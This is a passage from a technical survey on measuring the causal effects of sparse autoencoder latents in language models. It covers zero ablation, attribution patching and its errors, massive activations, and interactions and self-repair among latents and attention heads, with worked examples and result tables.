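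An earlier version of the paper used only each dictionary's own tokens and concluded that causal importance is not a property of the latent. Noël retracted that claim after the shared-token experiment. In the analysis behind the retracted claim, differences between tokens for the same latent in the same dictionary accounted for 67.4% of the variance, differences between latents for 16.9%, and differences between dictionaries for 3.2%. Noël still cites the 67.4% as evidence that position matters more than the choice of dictionary. But the exact share is doubtful, because it comes from the smallest text sample and Noël writes in an appendix that later results supersede that analysis. There is also no obvious way to correct for the variation between tokens, since the token's place in the text and the strength of the activation together explained only 0.5% of it.

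Noël's dictionaries are small by current standards, but the disagreement about tokens also appears in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models. Across 15 pairs of these dictionaries, matched latents had the same top token 30% to 48% of the time. Even latents with nearly identical decoder directions had the same top token only about 60% of the time. All of this evidence comes from Gemma models.

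The researcher must also choose the token at which to read the output, and this can be later than the edited token. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the effect three tokens after the edit was 38% as large as at the edited token. In layer 24, where only one layer remained to carry information to later tokens, it was 2% as large. Reading the output only at the edited token therefore understates the effects of latents in early layers more than those in late ones.

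### Averaging over tokens: latents for single words

A researcher can average the effect over every token where the latent fires instead of picking one token. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* for latents that respond to a single vocabulary item, such as "Manhattan". These latents are convenient to test because the researcher knows which word's logit to watch.

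The team found such latents by comparing each decoder direction with the model's input vector for every vocabulary item. They kept latents that were close to one item and much less close to the next. They then subtracted each latent's contribution in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and averaged the change in the logit of its word, leaving out latents that fired fewer than five times. For comparison, they ablated other latents from the same SAE with similar average activations. (Noël's survey of five ablation papers lists this one as not reporting where it measured, but the paper does state that it averages over all firing positions.)

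The experiments covered 208 layers across seven pairings of a model with a family of SAEs. In 178 layers, ablating single-word latents lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating the comparison latents, after correcting for the number of tests. This result held in all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, but in only 9 of the 26 layers of Gemma-3-1B with the Gemma Scope dictionaries.

The effects are consistent but mostly tiny. The median fall in the logit was between 0.002 and 0.03 in six of the seven pairings, and 0.37 in the other, Llama-3.1-8B. The logit is also a narrow measure here, because the latent fires on "Manhattan", where the model is already predicting the next word, and that word is rarely "Manhattan" again. The experiment therefore shows that these latents raise the logit of their own word, but it provides little evidence about whether the model needs them to predict the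 text.

Some of the effect also comes from the latent's direction alone. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, ablating a single-word latent lowered the logit by 1.91 on average, while ablating the other latents whose directions were closest to the word's input vector lowered it by 1.32. The single-word latents had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested this way across two models.

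The same ablations look different when measured by the word's rank. Cho and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activation vector directly into logits as if it came from the last layer, to check whether the word's rank at the edited layer stayed within twice its previous value. It did for 98% of latents in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 62% to 71% in the two Gemma-2 models. Removing the Llama latents thus had the largest effect on the logit but disturbed the ranking least. The team takes this as a sign of local redundancy, with other latents still representing the word. That is plausible, but a word that starts far ahead of other words can also lose a lot of its logit without losing its rank.

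The measured effect also depends on the layer where the ablation is made. In Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the final logit 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter, depending on the SAE. Yet early ablations in the smaller Gemma models disturbed the logit-lens readings of later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as late ones did. Some of this difference arises because early latents have more layers after them. Still, a researcher who looked only at the final logit would rate early latents as nearly irrelevant.

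### The size of the edit

Zero ablation subtracts $f_i d_i$ from the activation vector, so the size of the edit is $f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$, or $f_i$ if the decoder direction has length 1. Suppose ablating one latent makes an edit of size 4 and produces a KL of 0.02, while ablating another makes an edit of size 16 and produces a KL of 0.04. The second latent has twice the effect but half the effect per unit of change.

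Noël shows that dividing the effect by the size of the edit can reverse a conclusion. The median size of the edit ranged from 3.60 for the tenth of latents that fire least often to 14.76 for the tenth that fire most often. Noël compared the rarest tenth in a trained dictionary with equally rare latents in an untrained, random one. The trained latents had 0.683 times the effect of the random ones when measured by KL, but 1.687 times the effect when Noël divided each KL by the size of its edit. Both comparisons used the same latents and runs, and both differences were statistically significant, though the groups contained only 40 and 35 latents.

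Noël recommends the divided version for comparisons. It measures how sensitive the model is to a latent's direction, whereas the raw effect measures what the latent contributed on this text. A researcher who wants to know what drove a particular answer needs the raw effect, because a strong activation is part of the reason the latent mattered. Larger edits still tend to score higher after the division, because for small edits KL grows roughly with the square of the edit's size.

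The sparsity of a dictionary also affects the size of its edits. In layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues tested TopK SAEs that allow 25, 50, 75 or 100 active latents per token. The average fall in the word's logit was 0.152 with 25 active latents and shrank steadily to 0.036 with 100. When fewer latents rebuild the same vector, each tends to carry more of it, so ablating one removes more. Noël found the same with the dictionary where $k$ was 41. JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own firing threshold, showed no such trend, however.

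### First tokens and massive activations

The beginning-of-text marker often has an activation vector unlike any other token's. Noël found that a Gemma Scope dictionary reconstructed this vector badly, with a cosine similarity of 0.44 to the original, compared with about 0.93 at other positions. The vector is also so large that including it lowered the dictionary's explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5. A negative value means the reconstruction did worse than always guessing the average vector.

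The cause is that transformers produce massive activations, which are enormous values in a few entries of the vectors for a few tokens, often including the first. These tokens then attract a large share of the model's attention. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten language models and found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction.

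They trained several TopK SAEs per model from different random seeds and ranked the latents by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. In five of the models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random, so the ranking favored latents that depended on the random seed.

To see why, suppose the dominant direction is $(1, 0)$ and the vector to reconstruct is $(60, 0)$. A dictionary could use one latent with direction $(1, 0)$ and activation 60. It could also use two latents with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with activation 50. Their contributions are $(30, 40)$ and $(30, -40)$, so the second entries cancel and the sum is again $(60, 0)$. Many other pairs would work as well, and different training runs can produce different pairs. Removing one latent of the pair leaves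 $(30, -40)$ or $(30, 40)$. The edit halves the dominant component, but it also creates a component of size 40 that was absent from the original vector.

Delisle and Tan tested whether this sideways component causes the damage. With $v$ as the dominant direction, they split each contribution into two parts:

$$f_i d_i = \underbrace{f_i (d_i \cdot v)\, v}_{\text{parallel}} + \underbrace{f_i d_i - f_i (d_i \cdot v)\, v}_{\text{orthogonal}}$$

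They then subtracted the whole contribution, only the parallel part, or only the orthogonal part. In GPT-2, they did this for the top 50 latents, one at a time, and added up the rises in loss. The total was 4.83 for the whole contributions, 4.71 for the orthogonal parts alone and 0.06 for the parallel parts alone. In each of the nine models tested this way, the orthogonal parts accounted for at least 71% of the summed effect.

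Joint ablation gives a different picture. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the rise in loss from the top 50 latents was:

| Part subtracted | Sum of 50 single ablations | One joint ablation of all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.50 | 5.65 |
| Parallel part only | 0.28 | 4.43 |
| Orthogonal part only | 5.07 | 1.98 |

The single ablations do their damage by breaking the cancellation, while the joint ablation does most of its damage by deleting the dominant component itself, so the almost equal totals in the top row don't show that the latents act independently. Delisle and Tan also removed larger groups of 114 to 935 latents, chosen for their alignment with the dominant direction. The parallel part did more damage than the orthogonal part in four models and less in the other five.

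This is partly caused by using zero as the replacement value. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's active values with other positive values from the same latent, the share of GPT-2's top 50 latents with a match in another run rose from 5.5% to 83%. In Pythia-1.4B, it rose only from 6% to 27.5%. The training objective also matters. SAEs trained with the standard penalty on the sum of the activations had matches for 95% to 100% of their top latents. In the example above, the cancelling pair needs activations totalling 100, while a single aligned latent needs 60, so the penalty discourages such pairs.

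The simplest remedy is to leave the first token out of the loss, which in GPT-2 raised the share of matched latents from 5.5% to 70% without any retraining. This won't work for every model. Without the first token, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it stayed above 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Another option is to exclude every latent noticeably aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, which removes between 0.7% and 4% of active latents. The top 50 remaining latents had matches 77.5% to 96% of the time.

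The revised ranking also picks latents that are more useful for a specific task. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from the top 50 of each ranking and copied their activations between sentences to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the original ranking but worked in 32% of cases with the aligned latents excluded. The success rate rose from zero to only 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

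### What to report

A published ablation effect is much easier to compare with others if it comes with the following details:

- the tokens where the researcher made the edit and read the output, and how many tokens this covers per latent (comparisons between dictionaries should use the same tokens for all of them);
- the measure and whether it is signed, ideally with a flip rate beside a graded measure such as KL;
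- the effect both as measured and divided by the size of the edit;
- whether the baseline is the original network or one running on the dictionary's reconstruction;
- the results with and without the first token and other special tokens;
- the range of results across dictionaries trained with different settings.

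## Estimating the effect of thousands of features without removing each one

A prompt of 100 tokens with 300 active latents per token has 30,000 activations that could be set to zero, and testing each one exactly takes a separate run of the network. Attribution instead estimates the effect of each ablation from the slope of the output at the unedited activation vector.

### From a slope to an estimated effect

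Let $g$ be the gradient of the measurement $m$ with respect to the activation vector $x$, meaning the list of how fast $m$ changes as each entry of $x$ rises. For a small change $\delta$, $m(x + \delta) \approx m(x) + g \cdot \delta$. Zero ablation of latent $i$ makes the change $\delta = -f_i(x)\,d_i$, so its estimated effect is

$$\hat\Delta_i = -f_i(x)\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

The factor $g \cdot d_i$ is the slope of the output $m$ along the latent's decoder direction. If a latent has an activation of 2 and $m$ rises by 0.5 per unit of its direction, the estimated effect of removing it is −1. If the latent is set to a value $v$ instead of zero, the estimate is $(v - f_i)(g \cdot d_i)$. When the edit covers several tokens, the total estimate is the sum of the estimates for those tokens.

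The gradient $g$ doesn't depend on which latent the researcher wants to remove, so one forward pass and one backward pass are enough to compute it at every token and layer. The backward pass, which is also used to compute gradients during training, takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Estimating each latent's effect then takes only a dot product. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* introduced this technique to estimate the effect of copying activations between two prompts, which requires one more forward pass for the second prompt. Testing every attention head at every token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 120,000 real interventions, and Nanda estimates that the approximation is about 30,000 times faster.

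Nanda recommends using attribution to find candidate latents, then confirming them with real interventions. For this use, missing an important latent is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because ablating the candidates reveals which were flagged wrongly but not which latents were missed.

The estimate is exact if $m$ is linear between the original vector and the edited one. $m$ wasn't linear in the earlier example of two latents in different layers, where A's activation was $f_A = 2$, B's was $f_B = \max(0,\, 2f_A - 1) = 3$, and the output was $m = f_A + 2f_B = 8$. Near $f_A = 2$, each unit of A adds 5 to $m$, so A's attribution is −10. The real effect of zeroing A is −8, because B stops falling when it reaches zero, at $f_A = 0.5$.

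### Saturation and integrated gradients

The estimate can also miss an effect completely when $m$ has saturated. Suppose $m$ equals a latent's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher activations. If the activation is 4, the slope there is zero, so the attribution is zero, but ablating the latent lowers $m$ from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope over several points between the original activation and its replacement. Marks and colleagues use ten points. For zero ablation, if $s_i(z)$ is the slope along $d_i$ when the latent's activation is $z$, the estimate becomes

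$$\hat\Delta_i^{\text{IG}} = -f_i \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=0}^{9} s_i\!\left(\tfrac{k}{10} f_i\right)$$

In the example, the ten points are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The slope is 1 at the first three and 0 at the other seven, so the average is 0.3 and the estimate is −1.2. The true effect is −1, and more points would bring the estimate closer.

Marks and colleagues compared plain attribution and integrated gradients with exact interventions on 30 sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Plain attribution was generally accurate for latents and error terms, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so the team used them to find its circuits. They require more compute than the ten extra gradients alone, because researchers can process latents together only if none depends on another. The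 compute therefore also grows with the number of successive layers.

### Curvature after the edit

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the part of the network that comes after the edited component. They write the error as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change. For zero ablation, the first term is $\tfrac{1}{2} f_i^2\, d_i^{\mathsf T} H d_i$, so it grows with the square of the latent's activation. Earlier fixes used the curvature of the edited component alone. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large, and that the two had a correlation of only 0.04.

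A researcher can compute this second-order term without performing the ablation and add it to the estimate. If the edit is large, a single correction can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also divide the path into five steps and correct each one. They tested the methods mainly on attention heads. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects:

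| Model and task | Attribution | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, recalling facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too expensive |

The best corrections nearly eliminate the error in GPT-2 but leave most of it in the factual tasks. Those tasks replaced a word of the prompt with a random one, which usually disturbs the model more than removing one latent, so the percentages may be too pessimistic for latents. The correction also needs a separate calculation for each component, so it loses the main advantage of attribution unless researchers apply it selectively. Zhang and Wang flag components where the second-order term is large relative to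 the attribution. In Pythia-410M, their recommended threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

A few real interventions can also correct the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. They measure a sample of components exactly, drawing equally from those with large and small estimates, and add the sample's median error to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the remaining computing time to check the largest estimates. For the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. They tested neurons and attention heads, so it is not yet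 known whether the errors of SAE latents also share a sign.

### How well gradients predict real ablations of latents

The most direct evidence for latents comes from Guo and colleagues. They used four pairings of a model with an SAE, each at one layer, and eleven tasks that included recalling capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They zeroed single latents on prompts they had held back from the selection of latents, about 43,500 times in total, and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct answer. (Between seven and nine of the tasks had enough data for this part, depending on the model.)

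They then compared two predictions of that change. One was the attribution, computed from each prompt's own gradient. The other came from a linear probe, which fits a line between the output and the strength of the latent's direction on the final token across similar prompts. Multiplying the slope of this line by the change in the latent's activation gives a predicted effect. The table shows the results, with errors in standard deviations of the log-probability:

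| Model | Correct sign (gradient / probe) | Average error (gradient / probe) | Correlation with real effect (gradient / probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% / 21% | 0.026 / 0.329 | 0.94 / 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% / 22% | 0.097 / 0.216 | 0.60 / 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% / 17% | 0.082 / 0.196 | 0.57 / −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% / 35% | 0.009 / 0.308 | 0.97 / 0.42 |

The probe does worse than a coin flip partly because the comparison counts a prediction of zero as a wrong sign, and the probe predicts zero whenever the latent is inactive on the final token. Probes that average over all the tokens of the prompt mostly avoid this problem, but their signs still disagreed with the attribution for 16% to 54% of latents. The gradient's correlations of about 0.6 in the two Gemma models mean that it predicts the direction of an effect much more reliably than its size.

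The gradient also has to come from the same prompt as the ablation. When Guo and colleagues instead used the average gradient of similar prompts, the error doubled in GPT-2 and nearly quadrupled in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose a latent fires on one prompt in ten, with an activation of 10, and the output's slope along its direction is 0.5 on that prompt and −0.1 on the other nine. The average attribution is $-(10 \times 0.5)/10 = -0.5$. But the average activation is 1 and the average slope is −0.04, so using the averages gives $-(1 \times -0.04) = +0.04$, which has the wrong sign. In the experiments, accounting for how activation and slope vary together reversed the sign for 4% to 26% of latents.

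Guo and colleagues also used their steering tests to check how far along the decoder direction the estimate stays accurate. With very small steps, the median ratio of real to estimated effect was 1.00. With steps equal to the latent's highest recorded activation, the estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the latents that a statistical importance test had picked. With steps five times as large, the share rose to between 65% and 74%.

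The rankings also got worse as the steps grew. Across 28 combinations of a model and a task, attribution identified the latent with the strongest response per unit of change in all 28 when the steps were one standard deviation, in 16 at the highest activation, and in 5 at five times that level. Guessing would have succeeded in about 3. Zero ablation never removes more than the latent's activation on the token, so it mostly falls in the range where attribution works, but clamping a latent at several times its maximum falls outside that range.

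### Why activation data cannot settle the effect

Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference between association and effect with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. The importance test, which uses only activations and outputs, selected 39 latents for the task. Zeroing its first-ranked latent changed the probability to 0.353, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter as large. Attribution predicted both results well, with estimates of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations against real changes of 0.015 and 0.201. This was the only example that met a selection rule designed to favour attribution, so it doesn't show how often the rankings disagree this badly.

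More data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily fix the ranking. Suppose every activation vector in a dataset has three entries and the third is always 2. One network computes $m = x_1$, and another computes $m = x_1 + 10(x_3 - 2)$. Their outputs match on every example, so any correlation, probe or statistical test on this data will give the same result for both. But an ablation that lowers the third entry from 2 to 1 has no effect on the first network and changes the output of the second by −10. The data contain no information about the effect of this edit because the third entry never varies.

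Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves the activations in a direction in which the data never vary, the data are compatible with any first-order effect, positive or negative, unless the researcher has other grounds for restricting how the output can behave. In their evaluation, each group of comparable prompts contained at most eleven prompts, so the activations within a group could vary in at most ten directions, and a typical edit along a decoder direction lay almost entirely outside them. A larger and more varied dataset would cover more directions, though correlated features could still mislead a probe. The gradient avoids the problem because it is computed from the network itself, which determines the output even for activations that no prompt produces.

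A latent's direction can be as misleading as its activations. Mohamed Bal's July 2026 audit, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, used the toy model mentioned earlier, which represents 22 features well in 8 dimensions. Bal trained two SAEs on it, one good and one deliberately poor. For each feature, Bal found the latent whose decoder direction was closest to the feature's direction, then zeroed that latent on inputs where only that feature was present.

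In the good SAE, all 22 features had a close match, but 2 of the matching latents never fired when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. In the poor SAE, the same was true of 3 of the 18 close matches. An earlier run gave a higher figure for the poor SAE, 17 out of 22. The abstract describes all 17 as recovered, but only about a tenth of that SAE's features had close matches on average, so most of the 17 probably never matched well.

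The close matches failed because the toy network had stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine similarity of −0.9998, and the good SAE covered both with one latent. Activations can't be negative, so the latent was active only for feature 1. Bal ignored the sign when matching directions, so the latent counted as a nearly perfect match for both features. Forcing it to a negative value raised the output for feature 8 about 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average, even though ablating it had no effect.

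Attribution correctly predicts that ablating an inactive latent has no effect, because a latent with zero activation has zero attribution, however steep the slope along its direction. Ranking latents by slope alone would measure what they could do if they were active. Checking whether a latent fires takes little compute and distinguishes an inactive latent from one that fires without affecting the output.

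The audit used only one training run per SAE. Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2. There, 7 of 83 concepts had a matching latent under a much looser standard, and one of those 7 latents never fired.

### Influence through a graph of latents

Circuit tracing extends attribution from a latent's effect on the output to its effect on other latents. For each pair, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the earlier latent's activation by its direct effect per unit on the later one, with attention patterns held fixed. To include indirect routes, they take the absolute values of these numbers and scale them so that the inputs to each latent add up to 1. If $P$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence over paths of every length is

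$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I - P)^{-1} - I$$

For example, if latent A supplies 80% of latent B's input, and the output gets 50% of its input from B and 10% directly from A, then A's influence on the output is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5$.

The team tested this measure by ablating every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and recording how much the later latents changed. The Spearman rank correlation between influence and measured effect was 0.72. Influence also predicted the KL divergence caused by an ablation better than direct effects alone, and activation strength was the worst predictor of the three. In a similar test on the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], *DifFRACT* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.68.

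These correlations somewhat overstate how accurate the estimates are. Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching, which prevents the MLP layers in the edited range from reacting, and they acknowledge that with attention also frozen, the direct connections in a graph are almost certain to be confirmed. Influence also doesn't indicate whether removing a latent will raise or lower the output, because the calculation uses absolute values.

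A graph's predictions about the effects of a change are less reliable for latents more layers away. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the simplified version that the graph describes. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Over further layers, their directions gradually diverged, and their sizes could become very different. The team suspects that normalisation is responsible, because the original model rescales its activation vectors at each layer according to their current size, while the simplified version keeps the scaling from the unedited run.

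### Why attributions always add up

A joint ablation of several latents in one layer changes the activation vector by $-\sum_i f_i d_i$. The first-order estimate of its effect is

$$g \cdot \Bigl(-\sum_i f_i d_i\Bigr) = \sum_i \hat\Delta_i$$

which is the sum of the single attributions. The estimated interaction is therefore zero for every group, whatever the network does. Suppose that $m = f_1 f_2$ and both activations are 2, so $m = 4$. Removing either latent lowers $m$ to 0, and attribution correctly gives −4 for each. Removing both also lowers $m$ to 0, a joint effect of −4, but the attributions add up to −8. Both single estimates are perfect and the group estimate is twice as large as it should be.

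Better single estimates don't solve this, because they omit the interaction between latents. To second order, the interaction between two latents is $f_1 f_2\, d_1^{\mathsf T} H d_2$, which equals 4 in this example and accounts for the whole discrepancy. Zhang and Wang correct each component for its own curvature but leave out the interaction terms between pairs, because the number of calculations would grow with the square of the number of components. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate single effects don't guarantee that a circuit will behave as expected under a joint intervention.

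When latents are in different layers, adding their attributions can also count the same effect twice. In the example with latents A and B, the attributions of −10 and −6 add up to −16, but removing both latents lowers $m$ by only 8, because A's attribution already includes the part of its effect that passes through B. Nanda therefore adds scores only for components in the same layer, and considers the method badly suited to studying how several components work together.

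On the prompt about Turkey, Guo and colleagues also removed ten latents chosen by attribution. The latents' estimated individual effects added up to 0.479 standard deviations, but removing them together had an effect of 0.381. On a similar prompt about Lebanon, the figures were 0.187 and 0.188. The gap on the Turkey prompt could come from interactions among the latents or from errors in the individual estimates. Separating the two would require ablating each latent on its own.

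## Why removing features singly and together gives different answers

A researcher who removes two latents one at a time and then together can measure their interaction directly, with no error from gradient estimates. Let $D(S)$ be the drop in the measurement $m$ when the researcher removes the group $S$:

$$D(S) = m(x) - m(x \mid S \text{ removed})$$

This has the opposite sign to the $\Delta_i$ used so far, so a positive drop means that the group was raising the output. The interaction of latents $a$ and $b$ is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

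$$I_{ab} = D(ab) - D(a) - D(b)$$

If both latents raise the output, a positive interaction makes the joint effect superadditive and a negative one makes it subadditive.

When two features are removed from the same layer, the changes to the activation vector add up, so any interaction comes from the layers after the edit. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that later computation can make the two effects reinforce or suppress each other.

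For a larger group $T$, the general inclusion-exclusion formula adds and subtracts the effects of all its subsets:

$$I_T = \sum_{A \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|A|}\, D(A)$$

With three latents, this gives

$$I_{abc} = D(abc) - \bigl(I_{ab} + I_{ac} + I_{bc}\bigr) - \bigl(D(a) + D(b) + D(c)\bigr)$$

The joint effect of a group is then the sum of its members' single effects and the interactions of every subset with two or more members. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) proves the same decomposition for experiments that copy activations from another prompt. A group of ten latents has 1,013 such subsets, so researchers rarely measure them all. (Fitted interaction models and Shapley values, covered later, are ways of summarising them.)

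### Four cases

Suppose that latents $a$ and $b$ are in the same layer, that both have an activation of 1, and that the researcher sets them to zero. The table shows the drop in the output $y$ for four ways in which the network could use them:

| Case | Remove $a$ | Remove $b$ | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, $y = \min(1,\, a+b)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Mutual dependence, $y = ab$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
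| Cancellation, $y = a - b$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold, measured in logits | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Threshold, measured in accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

In the backup case, either latent can produce the whole output, so each looks irrelevant when removed alone. A researcher who discarded every latent that had no effect when removed alone would discard both. In the earlier example of mutual dependence, $m = f_1 f_2$, adding the effects of removing each latent alone counts the output twice.

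If removing one latent raises the output by 1 and removing another lowers it by 1, removing both leaves the output unchanged. The joint effect equals the sum of the individual effects, so the latents don't interact. But a joint effect of zero doesn't show that the latents in a group are inactive or unused.

In the threshold case, each of the two latents adds 1.5 to the margin by which the correct answer's logit beats its rival, and the rest of the network subtracts 1, leaving a margin of 2. Removing one latent lowers the margin to 0.5, so the model still answers correctly. Removing both lowers it to −1, so the model answers incorrectly. The latents contribute independently to the margin, but they look like backups when measured by accuracy. They also appear to interact when measured by probability. If there are only two possible answers, removing either latent lowers the probability of the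 correct one by 0.26, while removing both lowers it by 0.61, more than the two separate drops combined. It is therefore worth checking whether a superadditive effect in accuracy or probability also appears in the logit margin before attributing it to backups.

Testing every pair can miss backups among three or more latents. If any of three latents can produce the output alone, $y = \min(1,\, a+b+c)$, then no single or pair ablation has any effect, but removing all three lowers the output by 1. The three-way interaction is +1. It is also +1 for $y = abc$, where all three latents are necessary, because the joint effect is 1 while the three single effects of 1 and the three pairwise interactions of −1 sum to 0. The sign of a higher-order interaction therefore doesn't distinguish backups from mutual dependence. Comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single effects does distinguish them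 in these examples. The joint effect is 1 in both cases, but the single effects sum to 0 for the backups and 3 for the mutually dependent latents.

### Removing parts and restoring them

An ablation starts from an intact run and removes something. A researcher can also start from a corrupted run, in which a changed prompt has eliminated the behaviour, and restore some of the original activations. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call copying corrupted activations into an intact run "noising" and the reverse "denoising". They stress that the two can give very different results. Zero and mean ablation resemble noising because they also start from an intact run.

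When both latents start at zero, restoring either one in the backup case brings back the full output, so restoration identifies both latents, whereas single ablations identify neither. With mutual dependence, restoring one latent has no effect because the other is still missing. Restoration therefore identifies neither latent, although single ablations identify both. If the rest of the network is the same in both experiments, restoring $a$ alone raises the output by $D(ab) - D(b)$. The interaction measured by restoring two latents from the same layer is then exactly the negative of the one measured by removing them. In practice, this relation is only approximate because a corrupted prompt also changes other parts of the network.

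In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the difference to classify the connections in a circuit. Inputs that depend on each other form an AND gate, inputs that back each other up form an OR gate, and inputs whose effects add up form an ADDER gate. They search for a circuit once by removing connections and once by restoring them. A connection found only by removal belongs to an AND gate, one found only by restoration belongs to an OR gate, and one found both ways belongs to an ADDER gate.

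In a test on GPT-2 small, either one or two connections into the same component were removed. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The results for single connections partly follow from the classification, since the removal search would have found any connection that mattered much on its own. The method also requires both searches to return circuits of similar size. If one circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER connections that the other search missed, and the method will mislabel them.

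Chen and colleagues found none of the OR gates when they applied attribution-based searches to intact runs. As in the backup case, the output has saturated, so the slope along either latent is zero. Searches that remove connections one after another recovered some of the OR gates, because once a search has removed one path, the other becomes necessary.

Components in different layers can also act in series. In the earlier example where latent A feeds latent B, removing A lowers $m$ by 8, removing B lowers it by 6, and removing both lowers it by 8. The interaction is −6, although the two latents aren't copies of each other. Removing A already deactivates B, so removing B as well has no further effect.

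Restoration can miss the early steps of such a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the next token, where a neuron combines it with "Peace". Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the circuit. Restoring the neuron alone repairs it, because the neuron's original value already includes the information the head copied. Restoring the head alone fails because the word "Peace" is still corrupted, so restoration identifies only the neuron.

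### Self-repair

In the backup case above, neither latent responds when the other is removed. The output stays the same because the remaining latent is already enough. In self-repair, a later part of the network changes its output and makes up for some of what the ablation removed. Attention heads, MLPs and latents in later layers can respond this way, but other latents in the edited layer can't, because the researcher computes their activations before making the edit.

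One cause is normalisation, the rescaling of the activation vector at each layer. If the vector is $(3, 4)$, dividing it by its length gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing the first entry leaves $(0, 4)$, which rescales to $(0, 1)$, so the second entry rises from 0.8 to 1. If both entries supported the same answer, the increase would hide part of the ablation's effect.

Other self-repair comes from backup components that contribute little until another component fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier finding that these backups replace about 70% of the lost contribution. A component that adds 1 to a logit would then appear to add only about 0.3 when a researcher ablates it.

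The most detailed measurements of this problem concern attention heads rather than latents. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to Mary. The model should predict the final "Mary", and its margin, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", averages 2.57. Earlier research had identified three primary heads that write the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads that take over when the primary heads are removed.

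| Heads removed | Sum of single drops in the margin | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 primary heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three primary heads lowers the margin by only 0.28, which makes them look unimportant. Removing the other eight lowers it by 0.30, but removing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the drops from removing each head alone. Within each set, the joint drop is close to the sum of the single drops, so the interactions are small. The interaction between the two sets is $1.30 - 0.28 - 0.30 = 0.72$, so a researcher who tested each set separately would miss more than half of the joint effect. Removing all eleven heads still leaves about half of the original margin.

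Gong and colleagues also measured how much each set of heads adds directly to the margin. In the intact model, the primary heads add 2.52, the backups add 0.57 and the other 133 heads subtract 0.77. After the primary heads are removed, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The backups' contribution rises by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.17, so the known backups account for only about half of the change. But when the team removed the primary heads and held the backups at their original outputs so that they couldn't respond, the margin fell by a further 0.57.

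### Finding backups before they are active

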